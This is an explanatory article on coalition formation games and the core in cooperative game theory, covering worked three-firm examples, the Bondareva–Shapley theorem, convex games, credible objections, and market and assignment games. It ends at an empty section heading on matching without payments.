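# Coalition Formation Games: Stability and the Core

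## What a coalition formation game is

A coalition formation game is a mathematical model of people or organisations who can gain by working in groups and must decide which groups to form and how to divide what the groups earn. Economists and political scientists use these models to study groups such as cartels, customs unions and political parties. The models belong to cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory that starts from what the members of each group can achieve together.

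Suppose three firms, A, B and C, are looking for partners in a project. A firm that works alone earns nothing. A and B together earn 90, A and C earn 70, B and C earn 50, and all three together earn 120. The firms are the *players*. A *coalition* is any group of players who can make a binding agreement among themselves, and a single player counts as a coalition, so three players have seven possible coalitions. The coalition of all the players is the *grand coalition*. The *worth* of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff that S can secure on its own, and the *characteristic function* v gives each coalition its worth. Here v(AB) = 90 and v(ABC) = 120.

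An outcome has two parts. The *coalition structure* divides all the players into separate coalitions. Three firms can form five structures, since they can all work together, all work alone, or form one of three pairs and leave the other firm by itself. The *allocation* lists what each player receives. For example, if A and B form a pair and split their 90 equally, and C gets nothing, the allocation is (45, 45, 0).

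Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, had students bargain over ten games of this kind in a laboratory experiment at Waseda University in Tokyo. Two of the games differ only in the worths of the pairs, and their names here come from those worths.

| Coalition | 90–70–50 game | 100–90–70 game |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 0 | 0 |
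| B and C | 50 | 70 |
| A and C | 70 | 90 |
| A and B | 90 | 100 |
| A, B and C | 120 | 120 |

Both games are *superadditive*, which means that two separate coalitions never lose total worth by merging. In symbols, v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no members in common. With three players, there are only two kinds of merger. When two single firms form a pair, their combined worth rises from 0 to at least 50. When the third firm joins a pair, the total rises from 90, 70 or 50 to 120 in one game, and from 100, 90 or 70 to 120 in the other. Since every merger increases total worth, the three firms earn the most in total when they all work together.

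### Offers that never settle

The firms will not necessarily all work together. In the 100–90–70 game, for example, a round of offers can go like this.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Who gains by switching to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | (opening proposal) |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| A and C | 55 | 0 | 35 | A and C |
| B and C | 0 | 30 | 40 | B and C |
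| All three, unequal shares | 35 | 40 | 45 | all three |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |

C first proposes that all three share equally, but A and B can earn 50 each without C. That would leave C with nothing, so C offers A 55 to switch partners. B would then get nothing, so B offers C 40. A now proposes that all three work together again, on terms that beat the last offer for everyone. But those terms give A and B only 75 between them, and they can earn 100 as a pair, so they return to their earlier deal of 50 each. No division of the 120 would stop the cycle, because satisfying all three pairs at once would take 130. Shinoda and Funaki describe a similar but shorter sequence for a game in which the pairs are worth 100, 80 and 70.

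The 90–70–50 game has a stable outcome. Equal shares fail there too, since A and B can take 45 each as a pair. But if all three firms work together and take (65, 30, 25), then A and B hold 95 between them, A and C hold 90, and B and C hold 55. Every pair already has more than it could earn on its own, so no firm can offer another a better deal.

The cycle depends on firms accepting each better offer without looking ahead. A leaves B, where it gets 50, to get 55 with C, and one step later it has nothing. A more cautious A might have stayed with B. Theories of coalition formation differ partly in how far ahead they assume players look.

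### Two questions, and a common shortcut

The theory has to explain which coalitions form and how their members share the gains. These two questions must be answered together, because a member's share in one coalition depends on the other coalitions they could join. For example, if A and B have 100 to share, B cannot hold A to an equal split of 50 each while C can offer A 55.

Many textbooks nonetheless drop the question of which coalitions form. *Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) gives the usual reason, which is that the grand coalition of a superadditive game generates the largest possible payoffs, so the discussion can turn to how its members should divide them. This is reasonable because, if merging smaller coalitions would increase the total payoff, the players can share the gain in a way that leaves everyone better off, and sensible players with time to talk should find such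 a division. In the round of offers above, A found one at the fifth proposal.

The argument shows that for every smaller arrangement, there is a deal that is better for everyone, but not that the players will stay with such a deal. In the 100–90–70 game, any division of the 120 gives some pair a reason to leave. Shinoda and Funaki question the textbook assumption for this reason, and they expected the grand coalition to form less often in games like this one.

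A superadditive game may also give players no reason to form the grand coalition. Kalai describes a parliament in which a law needs 50 votes and three parties have 12, 38 and 49. Any two parties can pass a law but no party can do so alone, so a coalition of two or three parties has a worth of 1 and a single party has a worth of 0. Adding the third party to a winning pair leaves the worth at 1, so the game is superadditive, but the pair gains nothing by sharing power with the third party.

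Ray and Vohra (2013) report in *Coalition Formation* that free bargaining can lead to inefficient outcomes, where someone could be made better off without making anyone worse off, if one coalition's formation affects the payoffs of players outside it. This can happen even when players can write any contract and know all the relevant facts, conditions under which they observe that much of cooperative theory takes efficiency for granted. They also report that permanently binding agreements make such inefficiency common.

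### Binding agreements and self-interest

The players in these models can make binding agreements. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) drew the distinction that game theorists still use. In a non-cooperative game, each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. In a cooperative game, the players may communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements, as the courts do for firms.

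A coalition has a definite worth only if its members can make binding agreements. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2012) explains in *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* that such agreements resolve any conflict of interest inside a coalition, so the members take whatever actions earn the most for the coalition as a whole. That largest sum is the coalition's worth. If A and B could cheat each other halfway through their project, we could not say that the pair was worth 90.

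The parlour game "So long, sucker" shows what can happen when agreements are not binding. In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, the economist Martin Shubik (2017) recalled inventing it with Nash, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and two others. Players must form coalitions to win, and must also double-cross a partner at some point. Nash once double-crossed John McCarthy, who was so angry that he spent his few remaining moves punishing Nash. Nash objected that McCarthy could have foreseen the double-cross with a little easy calculation. In a cooperative game, the umpire would have held Nash to the partnership, so McCarthy would have had no double-cross to predict or punish.

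Forming an agreement is a different problem from enforcing one, and Ray and Vohra illustrate the difference with a cartel. Several firms in a market consider joining together, charging the monopoly price and splitting the sales. The enforcement problem is whether the threat of retaliation would deter members from breaking the agreement, for example by cutting their prices. Ray and Vohra assume that the firms have solved this problem. The formation problem comes earlier, while the firms are still exchanging proposals about costs and revenues. A firm that considers staying out has to predict whether the others would form a smaller cartel without it, leaving two sellers in the market, and whether it would earn more as one of those two than as a member of the full cartel. Negotiations can break down at this stage even if the courts would enforce every clause at no cost.

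A characteristic function cannot fully describe the cartel, because it gives each coalition a single worth, while the profit of a firm that stays out depends on what the other firms do. Theorists handle such cases with a partition function, which gives a coalition a worth for each way the players outside it can be grouped.

The models also assume that players pursue their own payoff. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". He did not think this fully described people, and he allowed that someone might value another person's happiness at some fraction of their own. In the three-firm games, such a person might turn down 50 in a pair to avoid leaving the third player with nothing. The standard theory can represent that choice only if the payoffs include the concern for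 others.

### When payoffs can change hands

A single number such as v(AB) = 90 fully describes what A and B can do only if they can divide the 90 in any way they like. Theorists call this assumption *transferable utility*. Money usually makes it reasonable. Kalai finds it accurate when each player's satisfaction rises one for one with money and everyone has enough cash to make the payments. The assumption fails in other settings. For example, the American programme that matches new doctors with hospitals has wages fixed before the market opens, and many people find paying for a human organ repugnant. Utility is then non-transferable, and the characteristic function has to give each coalition a set of possible payoff combinations instead of one total. If A and B could not pay each other, and their project brought 60 to A and 30 to B, the pair's only combination would be (60, 30), and A could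 not attract B by offering a larger share.

Shubik recalled that most economists in the 1950s thought the assumption made cooperative game theory virtually useless to them. Nash had already called it unnecessarily restrictive. Its defenders had adopted it to make the calculations manageable, and Shapley and Shubik pointed out in 1953 that cooperative solutions do not depend on it.

### Origins

The central idea is older than game theory. The traders in Edgeworth's book may "recontract", which means leaving one deal for another without the consent of everyone in the first. An auctioneer does this each time a higher bidder replaces the last one. Edgeworth called a contract a settlement when the parties could not all agree to any change, and a final settlement when recontracting among the competitors could not alter it either.

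The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied the formal tools, including the characteristic function, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their own solution, the stable set, is a collection of allocations in which none beats another, and every allocation outside the collection is beaten by at least one inside it. Economists were slow to take an interest. According to Shubik, Princeton University Press wanted an outside subsidy of $4,000 before it would publish the book, and the Princeton economist Jacob Viner liked to ask what use the theory could be to economics if it could not even solve chess.

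Younger mathematicians at Princeton took it up. D. B. Gillies studied stable sets and what they have in common in his 1953 doctoral thesis, and Shubik believed that Shapley gave the name "core" to the set of allocations that no other allocation beats. Shubik, the one member of the group expected to know some economics, pointed out that Edgeworth had essentially had the idea earlier. Who deserves credit for the core as a solution in its own right is still disputed. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who traced it to lectures that Shapley gave at Princeton in the autumn of 1953. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley, not Gillies, first defined it, in 1955.

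### Rival answers

Theorists have since defined stability in several ways. Under the core, an outcome is stable if no group of players could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Some theorists find this too strict and disregard a threat to leave if another player could defeat it with a counter-offer. In a hedonic game, where players care only about who is in their own coalition, stability depends on whether any players would prefer a different coalition and could form or join it. Bargaining theorists specify who may make an offer and what follows a refusal, then work out which coalitions the players would agree to form. When a coalition's payoff depends on what outsiders do, whether a group gains by leaving depends on how everyone else regroups afterwards.

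## The core: no group gains by leaving

The core is the set of outcomes in which no group can earn more on its own. A group that could earn more alone would have no reason to accept less as part of a wider agreement. Serrano (2007) defends the core on these grounds in *Cooperative Games*, arguing that when players can freely form groups, we should predict payoffs that no coalition can improve upon.

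The argument holds even if players are not fair or patient, as long as they notice a better deal and are free to take it. It also does not matter who makes the first offer or how long the others have to reply. Serrano contrasts this with non-cooperative models, whose predictions can depend heavily on such details. The argument does rely on one strong assumption, that players outside a departing coalition cannot stop it from earning its worth.

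### Two conditions

Suppose an allocation x gives player i the payoff xᵢ, and write x(S) for the total that the members of coalition S receive. If N is the grand coalition, then x is in the core when it meets two conditions:

- The payoffs add up to the worth of the grand coalition: x(N) = v(N).
- Every coalition S receives at least its worth: x(S) ≥ v(S).

Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, shows that a coalition S blocks an allocation x exactly when x violates one of these inequalities by giving S less than its worth v(S). If x gives S less than v(S), the members of S can leave, pay each member what x gave them, and split the remaining v(S) − x(S) equally, so all of them gain. If x gives S at least v(S), S cannot block x, because paying every member more than x does would require more than x(S), and S has at most x(S) to spend.

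The condition that payoffs add up to v(N) comes from applying the same reasoning to all the players at once. In a superadditive game they can never share more than v(N), and if they shared less, the grand coalition would block. Smaller coalitions can therefore be stable only if they earn as much in total as the grand coalition would, since otherwise everyone could gain by merging.

### The core of the 90–70–50 game

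Since the three firms share exactly 120, a minimum for the combined share of two firms is also a maximum for the third. For example, A and B together receive at least 90 exactly when C receives at most 30.

| Pair | Least the pair must receive | Most the third firm can receive |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | C: 30 |
| A and C | 70 | B: 50 |
| B and C | 50 | A: 70 |

The three caps add up to 150, which is 30 more than the firms have to share. Each core allocation therefore equals the caps minus cuts that total 30. The 30 can be split among the firms in any way. If one firm bears all of it, the allocation is (40, 50, 30), (70, 20, 30) or (70, 50, 0).

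All the ways to divide 120 among three firms form a triangle, and one firm gets everything at each corner. The core is a smaller triangle inside it, with corners at the three allocations above. Its sides are a quarter as long, so it covers one sixteenth of the area.

The allocation (60, 40, 20) lies at the centre of the core. A and B hold 100, A and C hold 80, and B and C hold 60, so every pair has 10 more than it could earn alone. Equal shares of 40 lie outside the core because C gets 10 more than its cap, leaving A and B with 80 when they could earn 90 together. The other two pairs hold more than they could earn, but one pair's objection is enough to exclude an allocation.

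In the core of this game, A can receive anything from 40 to 70, B from 20 to 50 and C from 0 to 30. The core allocation (40, 50, 30) gives B more than A, even though A is the more valuable partner, since A and C earn 70 together and B and C earn only 50. Serrano notes that the core is usually large and includes allocations that treat players very differently. A theorist who wants to predict or recommend a single division needs a further principle, such as the Shapley value, which gives each player a payoff based on their average contribution.

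### When three players have a core

The 100–90–70 game has an empty core. A and B can get 100 on their own, so they will leave if C takes more than 20 of the 120. In the same way, B can take at most 30 and A at most 50. These limits add up to 100, so the firms cannot divide the full 120 without at least one of them exceeding its limit.

A general test follows from adding up the three pairs' conditions. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the sum counts every payoff twice:

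(x_A + x_B) + (x_A + x_C) + (x_B + x_C) = 2v(ABC) ≥ v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC)

A core allocation can therefore exist only if half the sum of the pairs' worths is at most v(ABC). This condition is also sufficient when single players earn 0 and the game is superadditive. Each player's cap is then at least 0, and the caps add up to 3v(ABC) minus the sum of the pairs' worths. If the condition holds, this total is at least v(ABC), so the players can divide v(ABC) with each receiving between 0 and their cap.

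For the 90–70–50 game, half the sum is 105, which is below 120, so the core is not empty. For the 100–90–70 game, it is 130, which is above 120, so the core is empty. If the three firms in that game could earn 130 together, the core would contain only the allocation (60, 40, 30), which gives every pair exactly its worth.

Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, list five conditions for a three-player game to have a core, and note that superadditivity guarantees four of them. The fifth fails fairly often. If each pair's worth were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and v(ABC), one game in six would have an empty core.

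### The majority game

The simplest example of an empty core is a game in which any two of three players can take a whole prize worth 1, like the parties in Kalai's parliament.

When three players divide a prize of 1 and any two of them can claim all of it, the core is empty. A pair will leave unless it receives the whole prize, so the third player can get at most 0. This is true of all three players, so they cannot divide the prize without giving some pair a reason to leave. However they divide it, the two players with the smallest shares hold at most two thirds between them and can take everything by forming a pair. Since each player belongs to two pairs, giving every pair at least 1 would require a total of at least 1.5, which is more than the prize.

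Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability, since every proposal has some coalition that can upset it. This includes agreements between two players. If A and B split the prize equally, C can offer A a larger share. An empty core does not rule out agreement, since parliaments still pass laws and parties still form governments, but it means that the freedom to leave does not by itself explain which agreement lasts.

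A small change to the rules can give the majority game a core. Suppose A must belong to any group that takes the prize, so that B and C together earn nothing. A and B can take the whole prize without C, and A and C can take it without B, so neither B nor C can receive anything in the core. The only core allocation therefore gives A everything. B and C cannot block it, although A needs one of them to win. They could do better by refusing to join A separately, but this threat doesn't affect the core because they would earn nothing by carrying it out.

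Adding players does not always fix an empty core either. *Cooperative Games*, a chapter of lecture notes at Queen Mary University of London, describes an expedition that has found treasure, where any two members can carry one piece home. With three members, this is the majority game. With four, they can carry two pieces, and the only core allocation gives everyone half a piece. With five, the core is empty again, because every pair must receive at least one piece between them. This requires two and a half pieces, but five people can carry only two. The core is also empty for every larger odd number of members.

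### Sharing time among coalitions

To extend the three-player test to larger games, we need to see where the "half" in "half the sum" comes from. Suppose each firm has one working day to divide among coalitions, and a coalition active for half a day earns half its worth. In the 100–90–70 game, A spends half the day with B and half with C, and B and C spend their remaining half-days together. The pairs earn 50, 45 and 35, for a total of 130, while all three firms working together for a full day earn only 120.

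A set of *balanced weights* is a schedule of this kind. It gives each coalition S a number λ_S of at least 0, the fraction of the day for which S is active. For every player, the weights of the coalitions that include that player must add up to 1. Shapley and Shubik (1968) give a four-player example in *On Market Games*. Player 1 spends a third of the day with each of the others, and players 2, 3 and 4 spend their remaining two thirds together as a trio. The weights are 1/3 for each pair that includes player 1 and 2/3 for the trio.

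If the players divide into separate coalitions and stay in them all day, every active coalition has a weight of 1. Ordinary coalition structures are therefore a special case of balanced weights. A game is *balanced* if no schedule earns more than the grand coalition does in a full day. In symbols, the sum of λ_S v(S) over all coalitions S is at most v(N) for every set of balanced weights. The mathematicians Olga Bondareva, in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley, in 1967, independently proved what is now the Bondareva–Shapley theorem:

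**With transferable utility, a game has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced.**

The players do not need to be able to divide their time this way in practice. The schedule is a method for adding up the competing claims of overlapping coalitions without counting anyone's time more than once.

One half of the proof takes a single line. Suppose x is a core allocation. Every coalition receives at least its worth, so for any set of balanced weights

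Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ Σ λ_S x(S) = Σ xᵢ = v(N).

The first step replaces each coalition's worth with the amount it receives under x, which is at least as large. The next step groups these payments by player. Player i's payoff appears once for each coalition that includes i, multiplied by that coalition's weight, and those weights add up to 1. So no schedule can earn more than v(N).

The other half is to show that every balanced game has a core allocation. Manea proves this with linear programming, which maximises or minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. The problem is to find the smallest total payment that gives every coalition at least its worth. This total is never below v(N), because the grand coalition is one of the coalitions. If it equals v(N), the grand coalition's worth covers the payments, and they form a core allocation. If it is more than v(N), the core is empty.

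Every minimisation problem of this type has a *dual*, a maximisation problem with one variable for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each variable. The original here has a constraint for each coalition and a payment for each player. The dual therefore has a weight for each coalition and a constraint for each player, which requires the weights of that player's coalitions to add up to 1. Solving the dual means finding the schedule that earns the most. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest total payment that satisfies every coalition equals the most that a schedule can earn, so the players can afford that payment if and only if the game is balanced.

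In the 100–90–70 game, both answers are 130. Payments of 60, 40 and 30 satisfy every coalition and total 130, and the schedule of half-days earns 130. Because these totals match, no smaller total payment would satisfy every coalition and no schedule could earn more. The firms have only 120 to divide, 10 less than they would need for the game to have a core.

### Payoffs that players cannot transfer

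The theorem relies on adding up payoffs, which makes no sense if players cannot pay each other. In 1967 the economist Herbert Scarf found a version for such games that keeps the idea of a schedule but does not compare total earnings.

The three pairs can fill everyone's day. So in a balanced game without transfers, if each pair could give both its members more than they get in some list of payoffs for A, B and C, the three players must be able to achieve that list by working together. The same must hold for every other collection of coalitions that can fill everyone's day. Scarf proved that every game with this property has a non-empty core.

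Unlike the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, Scarf's theorem gives only a sufficient condition for a non-empty core. Shapley and Shubik note that some games without transferable utility have a non-empty core although they are not balanced. The proof is also harder because it cannot use duality. Scarf used an algorithm that moves from one candidate solution to the next until it reaches a suitable one. Shapley's *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) gives a shorter proof by generalising Sperner's lemma, a result about labelling the corners of small triangles that fill a larger one.

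### Convex games

Some games have a core for the simpler reason that joining a coalition becomes more worthwhile as the coalition grows. A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is how much the coalition's worth rises when the player joins. A game is *convex* if no player's marginal contribution falls as the coalition they join gets larger. Equivalently, v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any two coalitions S and T. Superadditivity requires this only when S and T have no members in common.

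In a convex game, we can easily find a core allocation by having the players arrive one at a time, in any order, and paying each their marginal contribution to the players already there. The payments add up to v(N) because each equals the increase in worth when that player arrives. No coalition S can object, because its members receive at least v(S) in total. When a member of S arrives, the players already present include every member of S who came earlier, and perhaps some others. By convexity, the new arrival adds at least as much to this whole group as they would add to the earlier members of S alone, and the contributions to those earlier members add up to v(S).

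The 90–70–50 game is not convex, because B adds 90 when joining A alone but only 50 when joining A and C. The table shows the payoffs to A, B and C, in that order, that the arrival method gives in this game and would give if the three firms together earned 160 instead of 120.

| Order of arrival | Payoffs if v(ABC) = 120 | Pair that blocks | Payoffs if v(ABC) = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (0, 90, 30) | A and C | (0, 90, 70) |
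| A, C, B | (0, 50, 70) | A and B | (0, 90, 70) |
| B, A, C | (90, 0, 30) | B and C | (90, 0, 70) |
| B, C, A | (70, 0, 50) | A and B | (110, 0, 50) |
| C, A, B | (70, 50, 0) | none | (70, 90, 0) |
| C, B, A | (70, 50, 0) | none | (110, 50, 0) |

With 120 to share, the method reaches the core only when C arrives first, but with 160 it does so in every order of arrival. The change comes exactly at 160 because the two most valuable pairs are worth 90 and 70, and Dehez and Pacini show that a three-player game in which single players earn 0 is convex when those two pairs have a combined worth of at most v(N).

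Convexity is a much stronger requirement than having a core, which requires only 105 in this game. Dehez and Pacini calculate that 30% of the superadditive three-player games that have a core are convex, if all possible worths of the pairs are equally likely. Worths in real groups are not random, so this figure compares the sizes of the two classes of games rather than how often they arise in negotiations.

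In a convex game, the payoffs from the different orders of arrival are the corners of the core, so every core allocation is a weighted average of them. *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) sets out Shapley's proof of this. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, also showed that the core of a convex game is its only von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set.

### How many conditions there are to check

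A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, since each player is either in or out and a coalition needs at least one member. The grand coalition's condition is an equation, and the other coalitions give 2ⁿ − 2 inequalities. There are 6 inequalities for three players, 1,022 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

Linear programming works well when we can list all the inequalities, but their number roughly doubles with each new player. Even checking one proposed allocation can take a long time, because unless the worths follow some pattern, any unexamined coalition might be worth more than its members receive.

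The Bondareva–Shapley theorem replaces the search for payments with a search through schedules, but this difficulty remains because the number of schedules grows even faster. We only need to check the schedules based on *minimal balanced collections*, which are sets of coalitions that can fill everyone's day but could not do so if any one coalition were removed. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli (2024), in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*, report how many of these collections there are for up to seven players.

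| Players | Inequalities that define the core | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 62 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 126 | 132,422,036 |

With seven players, a computer can easily solve the linear program with its 126 inequalities, while the theorem requires more than 132 million comparisons. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli say that the existing method for generating the collections becomes inefficient beyond seven players. Shapley and Shubik point out that in a superadditive game, we can ignore any collection that includes two coalitions with no members in common. For three players, this leaves only the grand coalition and the set of three pairs, which is why one inequality was enough.

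The theorem is therefore more useful for proving that whole classes of games have a nonempty core, as economists do for markets, than for checking a particular large game. If we know that a game with thirty players is convex, however, we can find a core allocation from the worths of only thirty coalitions, those formed as the players arrive one at a time in a single order.

### Are the objections themselves stable?

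Critics say that the core tests an allocation for all the players against objections from every smaller coalition, but does not test those objections in the same way. A coalition might threaten to leave on terms that some of its own members would then reject. Ray and Vohra trace this criticism to Debraj Ray in 1989 and Joseph Greenberg in 1990.

A game from Shapley and Shubik shows how such a threat can arise. There are four players, A, B, C and D, and nobody earns anything alone. Any two of A, B and C earn 1 together, but a pair that includes D earns nothing. Any three players earn 1, and all four earn 2. The core includes the allocation that gives everyone a half. But without D, A, B and C are playing the majority game, which has no stable division.

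Now suppose someone proposes 0.3 each for A, B and C, and 1.1 for D. A, B and C would get 0.9 between them, so they can block the proposal by leaving together and taking a third each. But two of them could then abandon the other and take a half each. The three-player coalition would break up as soon as it formed, so D seems to have little reason to take the threat seriously.

Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, examined what happens if only credible objections count. The definition of credibility starts with the smallest coalitions and builds up. A single player is always credible because there is no smaller coalition to object. A larger coalition is credible if it can share its payoff in at least one way that no credible coalition within it would block. The *modified core* is the set of outcomes that no credible coalition blocks.

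Ray proved that the modified core is identical to the core, even though only credible coalitions can object in the modified core. Suppose that a coalition S can block an allocation but is not credible. Whatever terms S chooses, some credible coalition T inside S can do better for its own members. T's members prefer T's terms to S's terms, and S's terms to the original allocation, so T can block that allocation directly.

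In the four-player game, A and B together hold 0.6 under the proposal but can earn 1 as a pair, so they can block it without C. Once they take a half each, neither can gain by leaving the other, so the proposal fails whether or not objections must be credible. Ray still preferred to define the core through credible objections, because this definition makes explicit why a threat is believable.

The result holds for games that a characteristic function can describe, where T earns the same whether it leaves the grand coalition directly or leaves S later. T must also be free to act from the start. Ray and Vohra show why with an example based on a model of political power by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Three politicians have 4, 5 and 6 units of power, and the ruling group shares a payoff of 1 in proportion to its members' power. A group can expel the others if it has more than half of the current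 ruling group's power.

Any two politicians can expel the third and increase their own shares, so the arrangement with all three in power is not in the core. But the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel the weaker one and take everything. The weaker one can foresee this and will refuse to join, so all three stay in power. Ray's argument does not apply because the politician who would end up with everything cannot take it alone at the start. Even the strongest has only 6 of the 15 units of power and needs a partner to expel the third politician first.

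Ray's definition also covers only the threat that some members of a new coalition will break away on their own, not the threat of offers from outsiders. In the 100–90–70 game, A and B's objection to equal shares is credible in Ray's sense, since either of them would earn nothing alone. Yet in the earlier round of offers, C broke up their pair by offering A more. Whether A and B should count on their 50 each depends on how they expect C to respond, and the definition of the core doesn't include that response.

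## The core in markets and matching

In the three-firm games, each firm has only two possible partners. A trader in a large market may have thousands, and any of them might offer a better deal than the trader has now. Few outcomes remain stable against so many possible objections, so the core's predictions are most precise for markets.

### Prices and the core

Economists usually explain market outcomes by prices. In a *competitive equilibrium*, all traders take prices as given and choose the goods they like best among those they can afford by selling what they own. At these prices, people want to buy exactly as much of each good as others want to sell. Every competitive equilibrium is in the core, even though nobody bargains or forms a coalition.

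To see why, suppose some traders could all do better by leaving the market and dividing their own goods among themselves. Each of them would prefer their new share to what they bought in the market, so they could not have afforded it there. At the market prices, each new share costs more than the goods its owner started with, so together the shares cost more than everything the group owns. But the group has only its own goods to divide, so no such group can exist.

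Small markets usually also have core outcomes that no prices would produce. Suppose each landowner has one plot, each worker supplies one year of work, and y workers on x plots grow a crop worth 100√(xy). If the market has only one landowner and one worker, they can grow a crop worth 100 together and nothing alone, so any division of the 100 is in the core.

With two landowners and two workers, the crop is worth 200. In the core, both landowners must now get the same amount, and so must both workers. Otherwise the worse-paid landowner and the worse-paid worker would together get less than the 100 they could earn as a pair. The core also rules out very low wages. If each landowner gets 70 and each worker 30, the two workers and one landowner get 130 in total, but they could grow a crop worth 141 on one plot without the other landowner. The range of wages in the core keeps narrowing as the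 market grows.

| Landowners | Workers | Wages in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 41.4 to 58.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 44.9 to 55.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 48.7 to 51.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.9 to 50.1 |

The competitive wage is 50. If a plot and a worker each cost 50, farming x plots with y workers costs 50x + 50y. The crop is never worth more than that, and it is worth exactly that when x = y. No one can profit by farming on a larger scale, and every plot and worker is employed.

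Edgeworth had argued in 1881 that adding traders would narrow the possible settlements in this way. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general version in 1963, for any number of goods and types of trader. Under standard assumptions about preferences, if a market grows by adding equal numbers of every type, only the competitive equilibria remain in the core at every size. In 1964, Robert Aumann modelled a market with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect the total, and proved that its core and its set of competitive equilibria are identical. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, gave conditions under which the core of a game with a continuum of players is a single outcome, which is also the Shapley value. One condition is that a coalition's worth grows in proportion to its size, as a crop doubles when land and workers both double.

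These results require every trader to be small. If one person owned 100 plots and faced 100 workers, the core would include every wage from 0 to just over 50. The workers can't grow anything without the owner, so they can't block a low wage no matter how many there are.

### Which games could be markets

In *On Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik proved that a game can come from a market if and only if every *subgame* has a non-empty core. A subgame is the game that the members of one coalition would play by themselves. The traders in these markets exchange divisible goods and money, and have diminishing returns, so a mixture of two bundles is worth at least as much as the same mixture of the bundles' values.

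Shapley and Shubik proved that a game can be represented as a market exactly when all its subgames have a core. Any group of traders is itself a market, so one half of the proof only needs to show that every market has a core. Traders can carry out any schedule of the kind in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem by dividing their goods instead of their time. Someone who would spend a third of the day in a coalition brings it a third of their goods and takes away a third of the bundle they would have had there. With diminishing returns, the traders' mixed bundles are worth at least what the schedule earns, so no schedule earns more than the whole market can, and the market has a core. For the other half, Shapley and Shubik started from a game whose subgames all have a core and constructed a market for it in which the players trade their own time.

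The 90–70–50 game could therefore come from a market, but the 100–90–70 game could not. The earlier four-player game has a core but cannot come from a market, because its subgame without D is the majority game, which has no core.

However, a characteristic function does not determine the market's prices. *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1975) showed that for any core outcome of a market game, some market produces that game and has that outcome as its only competitive outcome. For example, one market that produces the 90–70–50 game has (60, 40, 20) as its only competitive outcome and another has (40, 50, 30), although every coalition has the same worth in both.

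### Buyers and sellers who pair off

Many goods cannot be divided. In an *assignment game*, each seller has one item, each buyer wants one, and an item may be worth different amounts to different buyers. Shapley and Shubik's *The Assignment Game I* gives an example with three houses. The table shows what each house is worth to its owner and to each buyer, in thousands of dollars. The number in brackets is the gain from a sale, which is the buyer's value minus the owner's, or 0 if a sale would lose money.

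| House | Owner | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 23 (5) | 26 (8) | 20 (2) |
| 2 | 15 | 22 (7) | 24 (9) | 21 (6) |
| 3 | 19 | 21 (2) | 22 (3) | 17 (0) |

The best plan sells house 1 to buyer 2, house 2 to buyer 3 and house 3 to buyer 1, for a total gain of 16. It leaves out the largest single gain, 9 from selling house 2 to buyer 2, because the other four people could then gain at most 5. A larger coalition can do no better than split into pairs and pool the gains. An allocation of the 16 is therefore in the core if nobody loses and each owner and buyer together receive at least the gain from a sale between them.

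Prices of 22, 20.5 and 19 achieve this. The table shows how much each buyer would gain from each house.

| Buyer | House 1 at 22 | House 2 at 20.5 | House 3 at 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | **2** |
| 2 | **4** | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | **0.5** | −2 |

At the current prices, each buyer prefers a different house, and their choices produce the best overall assignment. An owner would switch buyers only for a higher price, but no other buyer would pay it, because each already gets a better deal on their own house than they would on that one, even at its current price.

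Such prices always exist, because no schedule can earn more than the best pairing. Suppose two owners and two buyers each spend half the day with each person on the other side. Their schedule is the average of two full-day pairings, so one of those pairings earns at least as much. The same argument works in larger markets, because any loop of people who share their time alternates between owners and buyers. The loop therefore has an even number of people and splits into two sets of pairs, unlike the three-person loop in the majority game. Shifting time towards the set that earns more never lowers the total, and enough shifts turn any schedule into full-day pairings. An assignment game is therefore always balanced, so its core is never empty. Shapley and Shubik prove the same result through linear programming, where the core allocations are exactly the solutions of the dual problem.

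In an assignment game, the core and the competitive outcomes coincide even with only a few traders. The house prices in the core range from (21, 20, 19), which is best for every buyer, to (23, 21, 20), which is best for every owner. The owners as a group receive between 8 and 12 of the total 16. Every assignment game has two such extremes, so the owners agree about which core outcome is best even though they compete for buyers.

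### Matching without payments

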